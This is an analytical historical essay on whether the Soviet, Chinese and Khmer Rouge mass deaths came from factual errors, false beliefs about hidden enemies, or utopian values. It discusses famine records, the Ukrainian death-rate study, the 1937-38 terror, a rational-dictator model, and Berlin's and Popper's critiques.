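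Historians also disagree about whether one explanation fits every region. Werth argues that from the autumn of 1932 Stalin's government deliberately worsened the famine in Ukraine and the Kuban for political ends, while the Kazakh famine was the unplanned result of destroying the herders' way of life.

Werth's account of who received food helps to show what the government valued. Everyone ate worse, and Davies and Wheatcroft report that deaths in Russian towns were twice the normal rate in June and July 1933. But large cities, major factories and railways were supplied first, and 92 per cent of Ukraine's excess deaths occurred in the countryside. Even among townspeople, the state favoured those it found useful. Berdychiv, a town of about 60,000 with many self-employed craftsmen, recorded 800 deaths in April 1933, a rate that would have killed about a sixth of its people in a year.

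### Mao before and after Lushan

In the first year of the Great Leap, Mao began to hear about deaths. In November 1958 he read that people in Yunnan province had died of oedema, a swelling that often accompanies starvation, and circulated the report as a lesson for other provinces. For the next few months he tried to restrain his campaign. At a meeting in Zhengzhou in late February and early March 1959, he criticized officials for seizing villagers' property without payment and defended peasants who hid grain from the communes. On 17 April he read that 25 million people in fifteen provinces had nothing to eat, and ordered officials to fly the figures to the provincial leaders. Twelve days later he wrote to the heads of village production teams, telling them to ignore impossible targets and promise only what they could grow.

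In the middle of this period, Mao gave the order in Shanghai to take up to a third of the harvest. Even his agriculture chief's most cautious estimate of the harvest was so high that, had it been right, the villages would have kept more grain than China had actually grown. The April report that 25 million people had nothing to eat should have made Mao doubt the estimate. But spring shortages were common in China, and he may have blamed poor distribution, as Stalin had.

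Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, sent Mao his letter on 14 July, during the leadership's meeting at Lushan. He began by praising the Leap's achievements, then criticized the exaggerated harvest claims and the waste of labour on backyard steel, and blamed what he called "petty-bourgeois fanaticism". He said little about hunger and gave no number of deaths, so the letter gave Mao less information about the famine than the April figures had.

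Mao had made several of the same criticisms that spring, but when Peng made them, he treated them as an attack on his leadership. He had Peng's letter copied to everyone at the meeting, denounced it on 23 July, and in August persuaded the Central Committee to condemn Peng and his supporters as an anti-Party group. The Party then labelled more than three million members and officials "right opportunists" or something similar. Local leaders who had closed communal kitchens or given families back their garden plots now had good reason to undo these measures, and the state took an even larger share of the harvest that autumn than it had the year before.

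Mao's concessions in the spring strongly suggest that he could see a connection between his policies and hunger. He may have thought in July that the danger had passed, because the summer harvest had relieved the spring shortage. That would partly excuse what he did at Lushan, but it would not explain why he was still recommending communal kitchens to the whole country in March 1960, at the height of the famine.

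China's official death rates show how many people died after these warnings. The last column gives each year's deaths above the number expected at the 1957 rate.

| Year | Deaths per 1,000 people | Deaths above the 1957 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 10.8 | – |
| 1958 | 12.0 | 0.8 million |
| 1959 | 14.6 | 2.5 million |
| 1960 | 25.4 | 9.8 million |
| 1961 | 14.2 | 2.3 million |
| 1962 | 10.0 | none |

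The total of about 15 million is lower than most historians accept, but the figures still help show when people died. If a similar share of deaths went unregistered each year, nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths came in 1960, and more than three-quarters came after 1959. By the start of 1960, Mao had known about hunger in fifteen provinces for over eight months. China still exported about 2.7 million tonnes of grain that year, enough to feed more than 13 million people for a year at Bramall's subsistence level of 200 kilograms a head.

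Schmalzer sees a growing consensus among historians that the top leaders knew about the crisis and chose to continue. The retreat began only in the autumn of 1960. In October Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province where about one million of the eight million people had died. On 3 November, more than eighteen months after Mao had read about the 25 million, the Party issued an emergency directive that restored garden plots and told communes to stop seizing property.

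Dikötter's case that Mao knowingly let people starve also draws on Mao's remark in Shanghai about letting half of the people die. The fuller version that Schmalzer quotes supports Garnaut's objection that by "people" Mao meant industrial projects. Mao had been telling the meeting to concentrate on industry for the next three months, and he urged those in charge of industry to be as ruthless as the First Emperor of Qin, a famous autocrat.

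On either reading, the remark is of little use in the disclosure test, because it does not show that Mao knew in March 1959 that villagers were dying, or how he meant to respond if they were. His handling of the April report and his return to the Leap after Lushan are much better evidence.

### What the Khmer Rouge leaders knew

Historians have very few records of what Cambodia's leaders heard about hunger. In August 1975, four months after the Khmer Rouge took power, the Party's Standing Committee toured the north-west. Notes from the tour mention shortages of food and medicine among people the regime had driven out of the towns. Over the following months the leaders still moved hundreds of thousands more people into the region, which they counted on for rice.

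In 1976 Pol Pot sent Ieng Thirith, the minister of social affairs, to inspect conditions in Cambodia's Northwest Zone. She later told the American journalist Elizabeth Becker that she had found people homeless and very ill. She blamed enemy agents among the local officials, and the leadership purged the region's officials the following year. She gave this account after the regime fell, when she had reason to shift the blame. But she had little reason to invent the suffering, so Pol Pot probably knew of serious hunger in at least one region by the middle of 1976.

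Nobody has shown that Pol Pot knew the scale of the famine in Cambodia. The four-year plan set a ration of 312 kilograms of unhusked rice per person a year, which would have fed people tolerably if they had received it. Regional leaders who could not meet their rice targets had good reason to hide it. But the national leaders travelled around the country and could see how thin people were. The evidence supports the charge that they continued despite warnings, but it is far weaker than the evidence against Stalin. It also concerns only the deaths from hunger and disease, not the killings.

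### The retreats of 1921 and 1961

Lenin's government had retreated from a similar policy a decade before Stalin's famine. During the Russian civil war, it seized grain from the peasants, sometimes including what they needed to eat and sow. In March 1921 Lenin replaced the seizures with a tax in kind and let peasants sell what they had left, which began the New Economic Policy. He openly called the policy a retreat, though he had not given up on socialism.

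In 1961 China's leaders went further than they had the previous autumn, closing the communal kitchens, importing several million tonnes of grain and reducing what the state took from the villages. That spring Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, visited his home village in Hunan. According to Schmalzer, a peasant told Liu that three-tenths of the disaster was natural and seven-tenths man-made. Liu repeated those proportions to thousands of officials in January 1962.

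China's planners also seem to have changed their minds about how to increase farm output. Gao (2017), in *Industrialization and China's Agricultural Development, 1949–1985*, argues that in the 1950s they thought reorganizing the farms would be enough, without much help from industry. After the famine they invested more in producing fertilizer and farm machinery. The share of industrial investment that went to industries supporting agriculture rose from 2.9 per cent in 1953–57 to 9 per cent in 1963–65.

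These retreats are good evidence for the error view. Lenin and Mao still wanted socialism and industry after they changed policy, so those aims did not require the policies that had starved people. If they had seen the consequences sooner, they might have retreated sooner and saved many lives.

Lenin's government had known for a long time that villages were hungry, but he ended the seizures only when it was in danger, with peasants in armed revolt and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base in mutiny. The change came too late to prevent a famine, which killed around five million people after a drought that summer. The government did admit to that famine and accept American food, and Davies and Wheatcroft stress how different this was from Stalin's response. But as Ellman points out, it resumed grain exports in 1922–23 to pay for the revival of industry, while people were still starving and Americans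 were still feeding them.

Mao could act faster when a retreat did not threaten industry or his authority. He called off the killing of sparrows four months after reading the scientists' report, but the emergency directive of November 1960 took more than four times as long. Ending the Leap, by contrast, meant admitting that Peng had been largely right. Much of the imported grain went to the big cities. The government also moved some twenty million people from the towns to the countryside, where the state did not have to guarantee them a ration. Mao would accept smaller and better-supplied collectives, but he would not give them up to get more food. In 1962, when several provinces had let families farm their own plots of collective land and harvests were recovering, he ended the practice.

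### Knowing of hunger without knowing its cause

A defender of the error view could accept all these dates and still object that a leader who knows people are hungry may not know why, and may sincerely respond in a way that makes the famine worse. In his letter of June 1932, Stalin blamed the hunger on officials who had divided the grain quota badly despite a good harvest. That explanation called for dividing the quota better and gave him no reason to abandon collective farming or take much less grain overall. He also believed peasants were hiding food, so searching their houses might have seemed a way to feed everyone else. Mao likewise blamed the deaths in Xinyang on class enemies who had taken over the local Party.

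Leaders could still be wrong about the cause of a famine after they learned of it. Such errors explain much of what Stalin did in 1932, and perhaps Mao's belief in the spring of 1959 that the communes could work if officials behaved better. Correcting the leaders' explanations as well as their harvest figures might have saved many people.

Some measures can save lives whether a famine comes from drought, bad planning or sabotage. Imported grain and grain kept from export can feed hungry people, and families who are free to travel may survive in districts with more food. Stalin did not need a correct theory of the famine to stop exports, accept foreign help or leave the roads open. He exported grain to pay for machinery, refused help to protect the reputation of collective farming, and closed the roads to keep control over the countryside. Mao had similar options in the winter of 1959–60 but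 did not begin large imports until 1961.

The objection can still explain the closed roads if Stalin was wrong about the refugees as well as the harvest. His directive of January 1933 blamed the flight from Ukraine on enemies who wanted to turn people against the collective farms. If he believed this, he could have taken starving refugees as proof of a plot. But evidence to correct him was easy to get. His police sent nearly 200,000 people back to their villages in two months, and could have asked any of them how much food they had left at home.

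## Beliefs about hidden enemies, in famine and in terror

Soviet leaders had blamed enemies for missing grain long before Stalin blamed enemies for the flight of starving refugees. This explanation came from their theory that a person's place in the economy decides which side he is on. A peasant who owned good land and hired labourers stood to lose from socialism, so they expected him to fight it, whatever he said. During the 1930s they came to judge whole nationalities the same way.

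These were factual beliefs, since a given farmer was either hiding grain or not, and a given Pole was either a spy or not. They also contained some truth. Many peasants hated collectivization, and the police counted 2.5 million people at rural protests in 1930 alone, according to *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006), an economic study of Stalin's terror. The error was to judge individuals by their group and to treat each policy failure as more evidence of enemies.

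### Missed quotas and hidden grain

A village may miss its grain quota because it is hiding grain, or because the quota is more than it can deliver. Suppose that 20 villages in 100 hide grain and always fall short, while 8 of the other 80 fall short through bad luck. Then 20 of the 28 villages that fall short, or 71 per cent, are hiding grain. If the harvest fails and 72 of the 80 honest villages fall short, the share drops to 20 in 92, or 22 per cent. An official who still assumes, as he did in good years, that a village that falls short is probably hiding grain will punish 72 innocent villages when they have the least to eat.

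Markevich and colleagues estimate that Ukraine's harvest fell from 16.8 million tonnes in 1931 to 9.1 million in 1932. In August 1932, Stalin wrote to Kaganovich that Party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against their grain quotas. He lowered Ukraine's quota, but he took the protests as a sign that the government "could lose Ukraine". On 14 December the Politburo secretly accused Ukrainian nationalists inside the Party and local government of sabotaging procurement. It ordered regional officials to crush all resistance and fulfil the quotas.

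Officials cut off goods to villages that fell short of their grain quotas, seized other food, deported peasants, and searched houses and yards for hidden grain. Any grain they found was poor evidence of hoarding, because a family's last food looks much like a secret store. The officials who tortured farmers in Sholokhov's district could treat every sack they got as proof that the farmers had been hoarding. If a search found nothing, they could conclude that the peasants had hidden their grain well.

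Some peasants did hide grain, but they can't have hidden enough to explain the shortage. By the economists' figures, rural Ukrainians needed about two million more tonnes of grain to reach the official Soviet food standard. To eat normally, they would have had to hide the equivalent of nearly a quarter of the recorded harvest, and people with that much grain would not have starved in such numbers.

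### The deportation of the kulaks

"Kulak" was the Soviet label for a supposedly rich peasant, though officials also applied it to many who simply resisted collectivization. On 30 January 1930 Stalin's government ordered the destruction of the kulaks "as a class". It set targets of 60,000 people to shoot or send to camps and about 150,000 families to deport, and aimed eventually to remove 3 to 5 per cent of peasant households. Local officials, police and committees of poorer peasants then chose people to meet these targets.

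The main signs of a kulak were his acreage, livestock and hired workers, which showed his wealth but not his intentions. By May 1930 the police had shot 18,000 people, imprisoned 47,000 and deported almost 100,000 families. Markevich and colleagues estimate that about two million people were eventually exiled to Siberia and other remote regions.

Gregory and colleagues point out that the leaders worried about mistakes. In February and March 1930 the Politburo complained that officials were treating middling peasants as kulaks, and that some regions had expropriated 15 per cent of households. The police reviewed appeals and examined tax records. But these checks could only establish whether a man was rich enough to count as a kulak, and nobody had to show that he had done anything wrong.

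The correction test is less conclusive for the deportations than for the searches. The leaders were right that prosperous farmers would resist losing their farms. If they had understood that these farmers were defending their property and not plotting against the state, they would still have faced the same resistance. Stalin wanted collective farms more than he wanted to spare those who opposed them, so he might well have deported the farmers anyway.

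### Why Ukrainians died at higher rates

Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, recalled Kaganovich saying that "every Ukrainian is potentially a nationalist". If the leadership acted on this belief, Ukrainians should have fared worse in the famine than other people whose harvests were just as bad. Markevich and colleagues tested this with records from 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, counting Ukraine as one province. These provinces held 84 per cent of the Soviet population.

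Since officials had inflated the harvest figures, the economists calculated the harvests from the grain the state had collected. A secret evaluation by the state planning agency recorded what share of each harvest this was. If the state took 40 tonnes and this was 40 per cent of the harvest, the harvest was 100 tonnes. As a check, they also predicted harvests from weather and geography.

They found that Ukraine had grown enough food in 1932 to avoid famine. The state took 4.2 million of the 9.1 million tonnes of grain, which left rural people with about half a kilogram each per day, below the Soviet standard of 0.778 kilograms. If Ukraine had fed its own towns and sent no grain elsewhere, everyone there could have had 0.79 kilograms a day. The other republics grew about a kilogram per person per day and did not need Ukraine's grain to avoid famine.

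The margin in Ukraine was narrower than this suggests. The 0.79 kilograms includes seed for the next crop, and losses of about 5 per cent in storage and transport would have pushed it below the standard. But that standard allowed for heavy labour, and people can survive on less. In the famine of 1921–22, the stricken regions had been left with under 0.628 kilograms. Ukraine's harvest was poor enough to cause hardship, but millions of people need not have died.

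To find out who died, the economists estimated an equation for each province and year:

*deaths the following year = b × (Ukrainian share × famine) + g × (grain per person × famine) + other influences + province constant + year constant + error*

"Famine" equals one for the 1932 harvest and zero for all others. The Ukrainian share comes from the 1926 census. The coefficient *b* is positive if Ukrainians died at higher rates than others in the famine. The coefficient *g* is negative if people died because their province grew too little.

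The estimate of *b* implies that a province inhabited entirely by Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians but the same weather and the same share of townspeople. The average death rate in ordinary years was 21 per 1,000. Grain per person had no reliable connection with deaths.

Several other results make a coincidence unlikely. The pattern holds when the economists leave out Ukraine itself and when they compare districts within the same province. It was absent in the famine of 1892 under the tsar, so Ukrainian farming or village life probably did not make people unusually vulnerable. Allowing for deported kulaks and lost livestock changes the pattern little. Death rates dropped sharply across the border from Ukraine into Russia, but this drop disappears once the economists allow for how many Ukrainians lived in each district.

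### How much of the famine the bias explains

Markevich and colleagues then calculated how many people would have died if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else. In this calculation, famine deaths fall by 92 per cent in Ukraine, from 1.51 million to 0.12 million, and by 77 per cent across the three republics, from 2.26 million to 0.51 million.

Both percentages appear in the manuscript that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted in 2024, where the 92 per cent refers to all famine deaths in Ukraine and the 77 per cent to all famine deaths in the three republics together. Other accounts describe them differently. *The Disproportionate Death of Ukrainians in the Soviet Great Famine* (2021), a summary of an earlier version by the American research organization NBER, applies the 92 per cent to ethnic Ukrainians in Ukraine and the 77 per cent to ethnic Ukrainians elsewhere.

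The 92 per cent figure is probably the study's least secure result. The calculation attributes the entire gap between Ukrainians and others to biased policy, so anything else that set Ukrainian districts apart under Soviet rule would also count as bias. It also starts from 1.51 million deaths in Ukraine, well under half of the 3.94 million that Levchuk and colleagues estimated after correcting for unregistered deaths. Applying 92 per cent to the larger toll would assume that the missing deaths followed the same pattern. Bias explained 54 per cent of Ukraine's losses when the economists used births instead of deaths, and 50 per cent when they counted children who survived to 1939.

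The evidence on grain is useful because it concerns something the government did. The state took a share of the 1932 harvest that was 18 percentage points higher in an entirely Ukrainian province than in one without Ukrainians. From this difference alone, the economists attribute 57 per cent of famine deaths in Ukraine, and 33 per cent in the three republics, to bias. These estimates are also rough, but they exclude any deaths caused by the closed roads and other measures. Biased policy therefore probably caused a large part of the deaths in Ukraine, and perhaps most of them.

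### Hatred, control of grain and suspicion

A government might take more grain from Ukrainians because it hates them, because it needs control of the land they farm, or because it believes they are disloyal. Better evidence could correct only the belief in disloyalty.

Hatred alone does not explain the death rates well. Ukrainians died at especially high rates in the provinces that mattered most for grain, and a government that only wanted to kill Ukrainians would have had no reason to concentrate on those provinces. Other minorities in the three republics did not die at unusually high rates, though the study leaves out Kazakhstan, which has no reliable death records and where famine killed a large part of the Kazakh population. The earlier version of the study, *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, interpreted the evidence as showing targeting for the sake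 of grain, "rather than an intent to exterminate Ukrainians per se".

A wish to control grain does not explain everything, because a government with no view about Ukrainians would have taken grain just as harshly from equally productive Russian districts. The Soviet government might have treated Ukrainians more harshly because they resisted more. Police reports suggest that collectivization met stronger resistance in provinces with more Ukrainians, although the difference could be due to chance.

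The figures cannot show whether the government acted from a wish for control or a belief that Ukrainians were disloyal, because either would have led it to press hardest on Ukrainians in grain regions. Markevich and colleagues suggest that the two may have worked together. The leaders could not tell a failed harvest from a concealed one, so they may have refused to lower quotas without proof, and demanded more proof from people they distrusted. If so, more accurate information about the harvest would have saved many lives. But the bias began before the crisis, since under the five-year plan published in 1928 the government already intended to leave Ukrainian areas with less grain than other areas with the same production target. The plan assumed harvests so large that nobody would have starved, but when the harvest failed, the government still took more from Ukrainian areas.

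### The killings of 1937–38

Four years after the famine, Stalin's government began killing suspected enemies on a far larger scale. On 3 July 1937 Stalin told regional Party secretaries to report within five days how many former kulaks and criminals they proposed to shoot or deport. Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the NKVD, turned the replies into Order 00447, which gave each region a number of people to execute and a number to imprison. Panels of three officials, known as troikas, approved the sentences without trials. At the same time, the NKVD ran "national operations" against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities with links to foreign countries.

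Gregory and colleagues compiled figures for these campaigns and for the first months of the campaign against kulaks:

| Campaign | Initial target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kulaks shot or imprisoned, January–May 1930 | 60,000 in total | 18,000 executed, 47,000 imprisoned |
| Order 00447, 1937–38 | 75,950 executed, 193,000 imprisoned | 386,798 executed, 380,599 imprisoned |
| National operations, 1937–38 | None | 247,175 executed, 96,556 imprisoned |

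The numbers under Order 00447 grew because Ezhov invited regions to ask for higher limits, and officials feared that modest requests would make them look soft on enemies. The Politburo approved some increases and the NKVD approved others on its own. Stalin endorsed many of the requests and stopped the whole campaign with a single decree in November 1938, which counts against some historians' conclusion that local officials drove the killing.

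The search for enemies in 1937 partly followed from the earlier one. Many of the kulaks deported in 1930 had survived, and some had returned home with good reason to hate the government. Stalin had probably made enemies of some peasants by treating them as enemies. Order 00447 listed former kulaks first among its targets.

In the national operations, a person's origins could be the only evidence against him. An interrogator told one Polish prisoner that the NKVD had nothing against him, but that he had to sign a confession because he was a Pole. Police were sometimes careless even about nationality. In the Perm region they arrested 4,142 people in the operation against Germans, and a later check found that only 390 were German.

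### Misread intelligence, prevention or personal power

The historian James Harris argues in *The Great Fear* (2016) that Stalin sincerely misjudged the danger he was in. His intelligence services warned him of foreign plots and invasions for years before any serious threat of invasion existed. CRASSH (2017), a research centre at Cambridge, calls the result a "grossly exaggerated fear of conspiracy and foreign invasion". On this account the terror was a disaster even for the leaders who ordered it, because it killed people who never threatened them.

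Harris's main evidence is that Stalin and his colleagues wrote about spies and conspiracies in private much as they did in public. If they had invented the enemies for show, they would have had little reason to pretend among themselves. In a hostile review, Kuromiya (2017) replies that Harris takes Soviet documents at face value. Hundreds of files from Stalin's archive remain closed, and Harris used no archives from the countries that supposedly sent the spies. Kuromiya also asks who built the intelligence system that misled Stalin.

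That last question matters most for assigning blame, but raising it doesn't show that Stalin was pretending. Police whom he rewarded for finding plots could have misled him, much as ambitious officials misled Mao about the harvest. In a speech to the Central Committee in early 1937, he told officials that wreckers and spies had escaped notice because people trusted reputations and past services. Michigan State University's *Stalin on Deficiencies in Party Work* explains that, by the speech's logic, an official who had found no conspiracy had not been vigilant enough. No honest report could have corrected the mistake of a leader who reasoned like this.

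Other historians think Stalin acted preemptively, because he expected a war and feared that discontented people at home would help the invader as a "fifth column". On this view, he needed to believe only that a former kulak or a Polish railwayman might become useful to the enemy, not that he was already a spy. Stalin remarked that it takes a thousand people to build a bridge and one to destroy it. This account explains why the police concentrated on border peoples and former victims of the government, and why they killed in secret. A ruler who mainly wanted to frighten the population would have publicized the executions, but the NKVD told relatives that the dead were serving prison sentences.

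The purge of the army is harder to explain as preparation for war. The authorities arrested more than half of the country's high-ranking officers in 1937–38, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2025). Stalin may have believed that the officers were plotting with Germany, as Harris's account would suggest, or he may have worried more about his own position than about defending the country.

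Stalin's desire to protect his own power is the most natural explanation for the deaths of senior Communists. Of the 1,966 delegates to the Party congress of 1934, police arrested 1,108, of whom 848 were executed. But Gregory and colleagues found no record of a serious attempt to overthrow or kill Stalin, and almost none of the ordinary people who died could have been his rivals. A desire to eliminate people who might help an invader probably explains their deaths better, provided that Stalin also greatly overestimated how many of them would have done so.

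The leaders do badly on the disclosure test, because they seem to have expected from the beginning that they would kill innocent people. In March 1937 Ezhov told his officials it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away". During the killings, relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 complaints a month, and the leaders set up no commission to examine them, although in 1930 the police had at least looked at appeals. Harris suggests that Stalin ended the campaign because he came to believe that enemies inside the NKVD had misled him, but he may equally have wanted someone else to blame. If he knew all along that many victims were innocent, we still need to explain why he thought their deaths were worth it.

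### A dictator who knowingly kills the innocent

Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, argue that a dictator who cares only about staying in power may kill innocent people without making any mistake. In the mathematical model from their 2006 version, the dictator falls if the share of enemies in the population rises above a limit, *θ*. He knows the actual share, *α*, but not who the enemies are. His police label each person as an enemy or not, and they are right with probability *ρ*. The share of real enemies among the people they label as enemies is:

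*s = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))*

If *α* is below *θ*, the dictator is safe and kills nobody. If it is above, he must kill or imprison this share of the population:

*m = (α − θ) / (s − θ)*

Suppose that 10 per cent of people are enemies, and that a dictator can survive if enemies make up no more than 5 per cent of those who remain. With perfect information, he removes 5.3 per cent of the population, all of them enemies. If his police judge both enemies and innocent people correctly nine times in ten, he has to remove 11.1 per cent, half of them innocent. If they are right eight times in ten, he removes 19.4 per cent, more than two-thirds of them innocent. He knows this and goes ahead, because he loses little when innocent people die and would lose everything in a revolt.

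The economists think Stalin killed more people in 1937 than in 1930 because he saw many more enemies and his police had a harder time recognizing them, since "socially dangerous elements" was a vaguer category than farmers who owned cows. He was also more secure by 1937, which in their model should by itself have meant fewer victims.

The argument shows that poor information can make mass killing useful to a ruthless dictator, but it is weak as an explanation of what happened. The model covers only three campaigns and none of its quantities is measured directly, so it could fit almost any outcome. The economists infer that Stalin saw many enemies partly from the size of his execution quotas, but those quotas are what they are trying to explain. They also rate the information behind the national operations as excellent because nationality was easy to look up. But the information was excellent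 only if every Pole was an enemy, which was Stalin's own assumption.

Their model also takes the dictator's estimate of his enemies as given, so it leaves open whether the danger was real. In the example above, if only 4 per cent of people are enemies, he is already safe and has no reason to kill anybody. But if he wrongly believes the figure is 10 per cent, and his police are right nine times in ten, he will remove a ninth of the population needlessly. The killing may therefore depend on a false belief even when the ruler reasons perfectly and has no sympathy for his victims.

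### How likely guilt has to be

Gregory and colleagues attribute to Stalin a "five percent rule", based on two remarks. In one, he urged citizens to report their suspicions even if they were right only 5 per cent of the time. In the other, which comes from a later history and may not be his own words, he considered killing worthwhile even if only 5 per cent of the dead were real enemies. The first remark lowers the standard for investigating people, but not for executing them.

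A rule like the second one follows from how a leader weighs two kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a suspect is guilty, and suppose that a missed enemy counts as *k* innocent deaths. Killing the suspect then seems justified if the expected harm of sparing him is greater than the expected harm of killing him:

*p × k > 1 − p*, or *p > 1 / (1 + k)*

If a missed enemy counts as 19 innocent deaths (*k* = 19), the threshold is one in 20, or 5 per cent. If it counts as ten, as in Ezhov's ten innocent people for each spy, the threshold is about 9 per cent. If it counts as only one, the threshold is 50 per cent.

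Suppose the police have a test, far better than anything the NKVD had, that identifies 90 per cent of enemies and clears 90 per cent of innocent people. They apply it to 100,000 people, of whom one in 1,000 is an enemy. The test catches 90 of the 100 enemies but accuses 9,990 of the 99,900 innocent people, so only 0.9 per cent of the 10,080 accused are enemies. If one person in 100 were an enemy, the test would catch 900 enemies and accuse 9,900 innocent people, and 8.3 per cent of the accused would be enemies.

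| Believed share of enemies | Chance that a suspect who fails is guilty | Decision if a missed enemy counts as 19 innocent deaths | Decision if it counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | Spare | Spare |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | Kill | Spare |

A leader with the 5 per cent threshold who overestimates the number of enemies tenfold will therefore kill all 10,080 suspects, 9,990 of them innocent. He would spare them if someone corrected his estimate, even with the same values. He would also spare them if he kept the false estimate but counted a missed enemy as no worse than one innocent death. In this example, the killing requires both his exaggerated fear and the low value he places on innocent people.

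He could hardly detect his error from the test results. He expects 10,800 people to fail and 10,080 do, a difference he could easily attribute to enemies clever enough to pass. To find out how many enemies there are, he would need independent evidence, such as actual sabotage or captured messages.

The number 19 can rest on a factual belief. A leader might value every life equally and still use the 5 per cent threshold because he thinks each spy he misses will cause 19 deaths. Stalin made this kind of claim in his remark about the bridge, and it could be checked by counting the bridges former kulaks had destroyed. If they had destroyed almost none, a leader who valued lives equally would have to raise his threshold, but one who did not care about the innocent would have no reason to.

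### Confessions under torture

In practice the NKVD's usual test was a confession, and interrogators beat prisoners until they gave one. A confession is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely to confess than innocent people. If torture makes nine in ten of both groups confess, a confession is not evidence of guilt, and the chance that the suspect is guilty stays at one in 1,000 or one in 100. Both are below 5 per cent, so even a leader with the exaggerated estimate and the harsh threshold would have no reason to kill the suspect, if he understood that torture had made the confession worthless as evidence.

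Torture also increased the apparent number of enemies, because interrogators demanded the names of accomplices. In one case in Novosibirsk, a prisoner's confession implicated five other people. If each of those five named five more, and so on, the fourth round of arrests would produce 625 new suspects. A leader reading the files would see a growing conspiracy. The confessions supported each other because the interrogators had dictated much of their content. The share of arrested people whom the police executed or imprisoned rose from about a third in 1930 to 85 per cent in 1937, which might have looked like better police work.

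People have known for centuries that tortured prisoners will say anything to stop the pain, so Stalin could easily have known to distrust these confessions. His government could have demanded physical evidence, or checked whether the supposed conspirators had ever met. But Ezhov told NKVD officers to beat and threaten prisoners, and Gregory and colleagues doubt that he would have done so without Stalin's approval. If Stalin believed the confessions, he was trusting statements obtained through violence that he had probably allowed.

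The Khmer Rouge used the same method at S-21, a secret prison in Phnom Penh. Interrogators tortured prisoners into confessing that they worked for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam, and into naming other traitors, whom the police then arrested. As Pol Pot's farming plans failed, more of the prisoners were Khmer Rouge officials accused of sabotaging the plans. The tribunal that convicted the prison's commander, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, found that at least 12,272 prisoners had died. The dead included children, whom nobody could seriously have suspected of spying. Duch told the judges that he had doubted much of what the prisoners confessed, but he sent them to be killed anyway because the Party treated an arrest as proof of guilt.

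## How a promised future was used to justify deaths

All three governments promised a future society without poverty or oppression. Writers who blame values for the mass deaths think this promise let people accept almost any number of victims. For example, an official who sends a child to be killed as a spy can hardly claim he thought the child was guilty. To defend the killing, he has to argue that it serves something worth more than the child's life, and he can point to the promised society.

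### A solution worth any price

The best-known version of the argument comes from Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford. In November 1994 he wrote a short speech for someone else to read at a ceremony in his honour at the University of Toronto. According to WORLD's *Back to the future of bad ideas*, he attributed the destruction under Lenin, Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot to ideas alone.

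The Great Ideas (2022) reprints the central passage, in which Berlin imagines someone convinced that all human problems have a solution and that people can reach an ideal society if they only do what is necessary. That person must believe that "no price can be too high to pay" for that society, and will think that only stupid or malevolent people could resist. Berlin thought that some people will kill "with a tranquil conscience" under the influence of writers who are certain that perfection is possible.

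Berlin's conclusion depends on more assumptions than he states. Someone can believe in an ideal society and still think that killing would not bring it about, or that it could be reached more slowly without killing. Even if killing is the only way, some number of deaths would be too many unless the ideal society has infinite value.

Berlin also thought the utopians were mistaken. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* explains that he saw no way, even in principle, to reconcile all the different goals people have. If Berlin was right, a leader who promises to satisfy them all is promising the impossible, and so holds a false belief as well as a dangerous value.

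The explanation is also very general. The New York Review of Books objects that Berlin traces the ideal of perfect harmony to the Enlightenment but leaves out David Hume, who gave reason a limited role, and understates how far Adam Smith accepted human imperfection. Lukes (2012) observes in *On the Moral Blindness of Communism* that the most general explanations of the disaster have come mainly from communism's enemies. That does not make them false, but a general cause does not easily explain differences between particular cases. Lenin and Stalin both believed in a communist future, yet they responded to famine very differently.

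### Why planners might turn to violence

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to explain how good intentions lead to violence in *Utopia and Violence*, a talk he gave in Brussels in 1947. He began with the common idea that acting rationally means choosing the best means to one's end. It seems to follow that a government must first decide what kind of society it ultimately wants, and then judge every policy by whether it brings that society closer.

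Popper thought this reasoning leads to violence because science cannot show which ideal society is best. People who want different societies cannot always settle their disagreement by argument, so a government that needs everyone to work towards the same ideal must convert its rivals or crush them. Building the ideal society also takes a long time, and if people change their minds about the goal along the way, the earlier sacrifices may have been for nothing. The government therefore has a reason to suppress criticism, even if it began with kind intentions.

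Popper's argument fits Mao's treatment of Peng Dehuai only loosely, because Mao crushed a critic who had not proposed a different ideal society. Most of the peasants and Poles whom Stalin's police shot had no plan for society. The argument probably explains the treatment of rival socialists better than it explains most of the deaths.

Popper recommended that governments work directly against definite evils such as poverty, disease and illiteracy, because people agree about these more easily than about ideals. This advice would have ruled out the rush to communism, but it offers little protection against factual errors like the one behind Mao's campaign against sparrows, which was also direct action against a definite evil.

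### Multiplying a small chance by a large prize

The reasoning that Berlin and Popper feared can be put as a formula. A leader should go ahead with a deadly policy if:

*Δp × V > D*

*D* is the number of people the policy will kill, *V* is the value of success, counted in lives, and *Δp* is how much the policy raises the chance of success. Suppose a leader thinks that achieving the promised society would be as good as saving one billion lives, and that his policy will kill 30 million people. The policy then seems worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 3 percentage points (30 million ÷ 1 billion), for example from 50 to 54 per cent.

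| Value of success, in lives | Added chance that outweighs 30 million deaths |
|---|---|
| 100 million | More than 30 points |
| 1 billion | More than 3 points |
| 10 billion | More than 0.3 points |
| 1 trillion | More than 0.003 points |

A leader can make *V*, the value of the promised future, as large as he likes by looking further ahead, since a society that lasts a thousand years will benefit far more people than one that lasts fifty. As *V* grows, the increase in the chance of success that he needs to justify a given number of deaths falls towards zero. If he thinks the prize is infinite, he will accept any number of deaths for any improvement in the odds, which is the case Berlin described, where no sacrifice is too great. Similarly, the more harm he expects from an enemy he fails to catch, the less certain he needs to be of a suspect's guilt before ordering an execution.

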